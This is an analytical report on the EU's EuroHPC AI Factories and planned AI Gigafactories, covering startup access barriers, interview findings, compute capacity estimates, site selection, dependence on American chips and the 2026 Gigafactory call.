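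This system keeps an expensive machine busy nearly all the time, and it works well for training, where a delay of a few hours rarely matters. Most startups are unfamiliar with it, however. Their engineers usually rent machines from a cloud provider within minutes, install whatever they want and leave it running. Many use Kubernetes, a program that restarts software when it fails and runs more copies when demand rises. Supercomputers are designed for different users. Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Factories: It's time to rethink the Cloud-HPC divide* that only people with specialised knowledge can set up computing resources on these clusters, whose traditional users are experts in parallel programming.

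Running a finished model for customers is even harder. A Playground grant covers the 4,320 GPU hours needed to keep two GPUs online for 90 days, but the grant then ends, the scheduler stops long jobs, and the centre may shut down nodes at short notice. During a heat wave in the summer of 2025, LUMI's operators closed GPU nodes in the daytime and reopened them in the evening, according to LUMI (2025). Someone training a model would have lost some hours, but a company serving customers from those nodes would have been offline for much of the working day.

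Garcia Lopez and colleagues call the EU's investment a potentially risky bet if it does not create the right conditions for startups. They propose running cloud tools such as Kubernetes alongside the scheduler on the same supercomputer. The scheduler would still handle large training jobs, while the cloud tools would give AI developers a familiar way to use the machine and keep services online. A drawback is that GPUs kept free for customers' requests are not available for training, and the machines are already short of capacity.

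Some centres run models themselves, so a startup can send requests to a model without dealing with the queue. HammerHAI's inference service is one example. Cyfronet, the computing centre in Kraków that hosts the Gaia factory, runs open-weight models (models that anyone can download) for clients who build applications on them. This helps companies that can use a standard model, but not necessarily those that need to put their own online.

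Moving code between EuroHPC machines can also take work, because LUMI has AMD chips, most of the others have Nvidia's, and the two companies' chips use different programming software. In April 2026 EuroHPC launched the Federation Platform, which gives users a single point of access to its supercomputers but doesn't adapt their code to different chips. EuroHPC plans to add the AI Factories to the platform in later releases.

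### What Polish startups wanted

To find out what potential users needed, Króliński and Lemke held ten interviews, averaging 45 minutes, with five AI startups, four industry associations and research bodies, and Cyfronet. Three of the startups work in healthcare and life sciences, one in space and one in defence. None of the five builds large general-purpose language models. Neither of Poland's two AI Factories was operating, so the interviewees described what they expected to need.

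| Concern or wish | Interviewees, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Storing and processing data in Europe, at least for some uses | 10 |
| Cost of computing | 7, including all five startups |
| Protection of intellectual property | 6 |
| Lack of usable data | 6 |
| Bureaucracy and slow access | 5 |
| An environment that the centre manages for them | 5 |
| Local support staff | 5 |
| Easy movement to and from commercial clouds | 4 |
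| Isolation from other users that an outside auditor can verify | 3 |

One startup wanted a decision within two to four weeks and access soon afterwards. The official times for all three of EuroHPC's industrial routes meet that standard, so the worry about bureaucracy may partly come from a lack of information about these routes. But the official times are targets, and they don't include any wait for a full machine to reopen.

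A faster application form would do less to settle concerns about data. One founder estimated that up to 95% of the company's value came from data it had collected and labelled. The company had bought its own computers, mainly because of cost but also to protect that data. Cyfronet replied that it holds recognised security certificates, separates users from one another and claims no share of their intellectual property. Króliński and Lemke recommend putting such promises into standard access agreements, where startups could read them before applying. They also found that most of these companies would probably accept an American cloud provider that gave the same guarantees.

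Four of the five startups wanted public computing time mainly for training. The interviewees disagreed about inference. One thought Polish factories should leave it to commercial clouds, which have data centres around the world. Another said inference is the largest cost, because training is expensive for a month or two, while a finished product needs machines around the clock for years. Króliński and Lemke suggest that separate funding for inference might help more than hosting it on a supercomputer.

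Marek Kasztelnik, Cyfronet's coordinator for the Gaia factory, described the aim as incubating innovation. Cyfronet is content to leave "credit-card-and-go" customers to the big cloud companies. It wants startups that have sensitive data or would otherwise have to sell shares to pay for computing. Once a product succeeds, the company should move to a commercial cloud or its own machines and free the capacity for someone else. This is a coherent answer to the complaint that supercomputers make poor clouds, but it makes the four interviewees' request for easy movement more important, because a startup that has built its software around a supercomputer's queue has to rebuild part of it when it leaves.

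The study is useful for identifying problems but much weaker as a measure of how common they are. Its counts combine the views of startups with those of associations and the host. The startups came from heavily regulated sectors, where data protection worries are bound to be more common than among AI companies in general. Króliński and Lemke conclude that demand for public computing is real, but they recorded interest in a free service that did not yet exist. They expect the basic requirements to be similar in other countries, which is plausible, but data from one country cannot confirm it.

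### Who has used the machines so far

Between December 2021, when user access began, and January 2026, EuroHPC awarded 145,161,896 node hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 each, according to EuroHPC JU. The total covers every access route and includes nodes without GPUs, so it cannot be converted into GPU hours. It also does not separate AI projects from simulations, or companies from universities. It appears to leave out nationally allocated time, since LUMI's 4,600 projects alone are almost twice the number EuroHPC reports for all its machines.

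Demand for GPUs is strong. In 2025, CSC counted nearly 7,000 users and 140 million GPU hours on LUMI since the machine opened, and attributed the growth in GPU use to AI. SMEs are interested too. FFplus, a EuroHPC-funded project, supports small companies that want to develop generative AI on supercomputers. Its second call for generative AI studies reached its limit of 250 proposals in less than 24 hours, according to CESGA, a Spanish computing centre that takes part in the project. FFplus also offers funding, so some companies may have applied mainly for the money.

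There is much less evidence about what startups have achieved with their computing time. Mimer's count of more than 200 companies covers any kind of support and does not show how many trained a model. The two success stories on the programme of EuroHPC's November 2026 webinar on the AI Factory calls came from life sciences and atmospheric physics (EuroHPC JU, *User Forum Webinar*, 2026). The atmospheric project, from Oxford University, uses machine learning to improve weather and climate models. It is a good example of scientific use, but it does not show what companies have achieved through the industrial routes meant for them.

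Programmes for startups are still new. The Barcelona factory's accelerator, which combines computing time with mentoring and training, moved from a pilot to full operation only in October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *Barcelona supercomputer opens AI tools to Spanish startups*). Many companies in the accelerator also belong to Inception, Nvidia's startup programme, and can now reach some of the factory's services through Nvidia's website. The studies from the second FFplus call were due to run from September 2026 to June 2027.

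## Can this network make Europe competitive in AI?

EuroHPC has enough computing power to train a very capable model, but not enough to support a developer that trains one such model after another and runs them for millions of users.

### What the machines could train

Several groups have trained language models on EuroHPC supercomputers. According to *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), a study by Lemke and Schneider for the think tank interface, the Latvian company Tilde used LUMI and JUPITER to train TildeOpen, which has more than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained ALIA-40B, with 40 billion parameters, on MareNostrum 5, and a European research consortium used the same machine to train EuroLLM-22B, with 22 billion. These models are smaller than large commercial ones, which have hundreds of billions of parameters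 or more.

The hardware could handle much larger models than these. JUPITER has about 24,000 chips, each with a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. Large training runs rarely get near the peak, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, which gives:

24,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 operations

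This assumes that one project has the entire machine and loses no time to breakdowns. Training partly at 8-bit precision would raise the total.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would therefore need about 3.6 × 10^23 operations, which JUPITER could perform in ten hours. In 30 days, the machine could train a 200-billion-parameter model on about 20 trillion tokens. In 12 days, it would pass 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about four months.

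### Sharing the machine

No EuroHPC user gets all of JUPITER for four months. Under the ceilings described earlier, industrial AI projects could use at most about 3,600 of its chips between them. A single company using all of those would need more than two years to reach 10^26 operations. The largest regular grant, about 4 million GPU hours on MareNostrum 5, allows roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge has one winning project, which could have around 1,400 GPUs for a year. If all of them were as fast as JUPITER's, they would allow up to about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a serious model.

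A developer also needs computing power for more than the final training run. Its researchers first run many smaller experiments to choose the data and design, and some large runs fail. After training, the developer needs more computing power to refine and test the model, and then to run it for customers. A European team with enough computing power for 10^26 operations but without the leading companies' methods would probably get a weaker model, and it would need many more experiments to develop its own methods.

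Private companies have far more chips for all this:

| Installation | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | in service |
| All EuroHPC machines | about 57,000 | start of 2026, in service or soon to be |
| Nscale and CoreWeave, United Kingdom | 120,000 | announced in 2025 for 2026 |
| xAI's Colossus, Memphis | 200,000 | October 2025 |
| Meta, all sites | 1.3 million | Meta's 2025 plan for the end of that year |

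Colossus, which one company controls, alone had more than eight times as many chips as JUPITER. The private figures date from 2025, and the gap has probably widened since then. The Colossus figure comes from Lemke and Schneider, and the figures for Britain and Meta come from *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025), a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS.

### The first 13 sites

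Both think tanks also examined whether the 13 AI Factories that EuroHPC chose before October 2025 are in the right places and have the right partners.

Kyosovska and Renda scored European regions on their scientific AI publications, AI patents and the venture capital their AI startups had raised since 2021. They scaled each measure from 0 to 100 and added the three. Inner London came first, followed by the regions around Paris, Munich, Eindhoven and Stockholm. Only three of the 13 factories, the French one and the two German ones, are in the top 20 regions. Existing hardware explains the choice of sites much better, since nine of the 13 already had a EuroHPC supercomputer.

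Job advertisements showed a similar pattern. In six countries, the region with the AI factory had the most vacancies for advanced AI skills in 2023 and 2024, but only the Paris and Barcelona regions had many by European standards. The factory regions also rarely work together. Kyosovska and Renda compared each pair of regions' joint patents with the number predicted from the regions' size and connections. Most pairs had none, and the Italian, Polish and Slovenian regions had no joint patents with any of the others.

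Users log in to a supercomputer remotely, which makes its distance from AI hubs less important. Kyosovska and Renda acknowledge that American companies also build large data centres far from Silicon Valley. They consider cheap, clean power a better reason for choosing a site, but found that only the Swedish factory, and to some extent the Finnish one, had electricity prices comparable to those at American and Chinese sites.

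Electricity prices are a fairly small disadvantage at the scale of an AI Factory. JUPITER draws about 16 megawatts at full load, so an extra €10 per megawatt-hour would cost about €1.4 million a year. The lack of cooperation between sites is a more serious problem. Most are too small to do much alone, and if the 19 national centres rarely worked together, they would lose much of the benefit of buying jointly.

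Lemke and Schneider found that at least ten of the 13 factories have a university or research organisation among their partners, and that research institutions alone lead those in Sweden, Greece and Poznań. Slightly more than half have a partner from the private sector or one whose role is to support companies. Only three offer contact with investors or other funders, and one pays for proofs of concept. Lemke and Schneider conclude that the factories suit public research well but are unlikely to increase commercial innovation on a large scale. They expect companies to use the factories mainly for prototypes and for adapting existing models.

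That is plausible, but a centre's list of partners is weak evidence of how well it serves companies. Mimer, the Swedish factory, has a research-led consortium, yet it had supported more than 200 companies by April 2026. The access rules are a better reason for doubt, since every grant lasts at most a year. Lemke and Schneider recommend that factories help successful companies move to commercial clouds, which the Kraków factory already intends to do.

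The factories do not specialise much either. Nine of the 13 cover at least five sectors, and only HammerHAI in Stuttgart concentrates entirely on local strengths, namely engineering and manufacturing. Lemke and Schneider want others to follow its example. Kyosovska and Renda make a similar recommendation after comparing each factory's chosen sectors with its region's record in research and startups. The match was good in Catalonia, for example, but weaker around Cologne, where JUPITER's factory lists finance although the region is stronger in digital technology. However, most countries have just one factory, and if it served only car makers, it would have little to offer the country's hospitals or banks.

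### The case for weaker regions

The two studies seem to disagree about how strong the host regions are. Lemke and Schneider use the EU's innovation scoreboard, which covers far more than AI, and find nine of the 13 factories in "leading" or "strong" regions and four in moderate or emerging ones. Bulgaria, Greece and Slovenia have factories but no leading AI region on CEPS's measure. A local factory can train people there, advise companies in their own language and give them a reason to try AI.

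Helping companies adopt AI could matter more to the European economy than another large language model. Kyosovska and Renda note that only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI in 2024, though about 41% of large companies did. A company that has never used AI would probably benefit more from an engineer who can judge whether its data is good enough than from 10,000 GPUs.

The funding rules also weaken the case for concentrating the factories in a few places. National governments pay about half the cost, and Bulgaria would probably not have spent its share on a machine in Paris. Kyosovska and Renda accept that spreading the sites gives more Europeans access, but warn against spreading out the much larger Gigafactories just for geographical balance. That distinction makes sense, because a small machine can be worth having for the support that comes with it, while a very large one has to attract enough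 users to pay for itself. Neither study measured whether companies near a factory adopted AI faster, so the benefit to weaker regions is plausible but unproven.

### Dependence on American chips

Most EuroHPC machines use Nvidia's GPUs and also depend on its software. CUDA is Nvidia's proprietary set of tools for programming its GPUs, and a team that has built its software around CUDA finds it expensive to change supplier.

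LUMI is the main exception to EuroHPC's reliance on Nvidia. It uses AMD chips and AMD's open-source software, ROCm, as will LUMI-AI and Alice Recoque. This gives EuroHPC a second supplier and some bargaining power, as well as staff who can move code between Nvidia and AMD systems. However, AMD is also American, so its chips would not protect Europe from US export restrictions.

Kyosovska and Renda distinguish control over data, control over operations, and the ability to carry on without a particular technology supplier. EuroHPC does well on data and operations, because public computing centres in the EU run its machines, but badly on independence from suppliers. If the United States stopped exports, the existing machines would still work, but EuroHPC would have trouble replacing or expanding them.

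Kyosovska and Renda recommend several remedies:

- EuroHPC should buy GPUs from more suppliers, even if none of them is European.
- Contracts for publicly funded machines should require open-source software and open interfaces, so that programs can move between systems.
- The EU should press Nvidia to open CUDA to other chip makers on neutral terms.
- It should work more closely with South Korea and Japan, which make the fast memory that AI chips need.
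- It should fund alternatives to GPUs, such as processors based on RISC-V and "neuromorphic" chips, which imitate the way neurons signal to one another and could use much less energy.

The first two are the most practical, because EuroHPC can write them into its own tenders. It has little power to make Nvidia open CUDA when a single American customer can order more chips than the whole network owns. Kyosovska and Renda admit that the EU currently has virtually no alternative to foreign GPUs. They suggest that the EU buy American GPUs now while gradually building European replacements.

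### Gigafactories

The EU is trying to solve the problem of scale with AI Gigafactories. Their legal basis is *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which the Council of the European Union adopted on 16 January. According to its preamble, even the best AI Factories can develop "mainly middle-range AI models", and the next generation of frontier models will need at least three to four times as many chips. A Gigafactory is meant to support very large models from development to large-scale inference.

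The funding differs sharply from that of an AI Factory:

| | AI Factory with a new AI supercomputer | AI Gigafactory |
|---|---|---|
| EU share of computing hardware | up to 50% | up to 17% |
| National share | the rest | at least as much as the EU |
| Private share | none required | the rest, up to about two thirds |
| Running costs | EU pays up to 50% | consortium pays everything |
| Public access | all computing time | in proportion to public funding |

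The EU can either buy part of the hardware or commit to buying computing time of the same value for at least five years. It must give away some of its computing time, including to SMEs and growing companies for their own innovation projects, and it may also give time to open frontier models that win an EU-wide competition.

Several rules are meant to keep control in Europe. The company that represents the consortium must be headquartered in the EU and have European owners. A public body made up of the Commission and the contributing states must approve any change of ownership, any move of critical assets out of the EU, and any sensitive access agreement with non-EU organisations.

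### The July 2026 call

EuroHPC opened bidding for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that the Commission wanted up to seven sites, each with at least 100,000 chips, and about €30 billion of investment, €10 billion public and €20 billion private. The Dutch technology organisation Holland High Tech gives separate minimums by size, with at least 100,000 chips at each of three large sites and at least 75,000 at each of four medium ones. Together these sites would have at least 600,000 chips, 25 times as many as JUPITER.

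Most of the money has yet to be committed. According to Stan, only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened. The January regulation raised the EU's maximum contribution to EuroHPC by a similar amount, from €3.08 billion to €4.12 billion, but the increase also has to pay for quantum technology. If the EU and the participating states split the €10 billion equally, the EU will need about €5 billion. The states' contributions won't be pooled. EuroHPC JU explained before the call that a country that promises money for a Gigafactory on its own territory keeps it if no site there is selected. A good bid could therefore fail because its government couldn't pay, even if money promised by other countries went unused.

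Bids for the AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers. Consortia rarely submit bids of this size three weeks early, which makes the lack of offers less alarming.

The next delay is more worrying. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU (2026) extended the deadline for the first of the call's two lots to 4 February 2027, to give governments time to finish their budget procedures and commit money. The second lot closed on 3 December as planned.

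Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target for the gigafactories to start operating. Consortia have 18 months from signing a contract, so EuroHPC would need to sign by the end of 2026 to be sure of meeting that target. It can no longer do so for the first lot. Late 2028 or 2029 looks more likely, because EuroHPC took 15 months to get from tender to contract for LUMI-AI, a much smaller machine.

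### Who would use them, and who would control them?

The Commission argues that Europe needs to be able to develop advanced AI on its own infrastructure and under its own rules, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Joint public purchasing is meant to give private investors the confidence to start. Investors seem interested, as an earlier invitation drew 76 expressions of interest, but these did not commit anyone to spending money.

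The main commercial objection to the Gigafactories is that demand may be too low. The consortium behind each one has to sell roughly two thirds of its computing time, but few European companies train models large enough to need 100,000 chips. Some of the startups that might otherwise pay for a smaller amount of time could get it free from the EU's share. The consortium also has to cover all the running costs, so high electricity prices would hurt a Gigafactory far more than an AI Factory.

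Bernhard reported in *Ausverkauft* in November 2026 that Tim Höttges, the chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, has set conditions for taking part because he thinks the call promises too little use of the machines. Höttges has an interest in better terms, but his company also has relevant experience. Its AI data centre in Munich has sold out, and it is doubling the number of chips there for nearly €250 million. Companies in Germany will evidently pay for AI computing when a supplier expands in steps to match demand. A Gigafactory, however, has to find customers for at least 75,000 chips quickly, and the Commission puts the cost at €4–5 billion or more per site.

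The other objection is about sovereignty, because the chips will still come from America, as Stan pointed out in *Europe opens bidding*. According to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, the Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to secure supplies, following up on the EU's trade deal with the United States. Consortia may also reserve part of their purchases for European startups. These arrangements involve more suppliers than the Nvidia-only plan that Kyosovska and Renda feared in 2025.

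Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) raises a different concern, that public money will guarantee demand for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says that EuroHPC has chosen to buy computing time in this call. EuroHPC therefore avoids owning chips that will be out of date within a few years, and investors get a reliable first customer. But when the purchase agreements end, after five years or more, the public will own none of the machines and will have to pay again for any more time on them.
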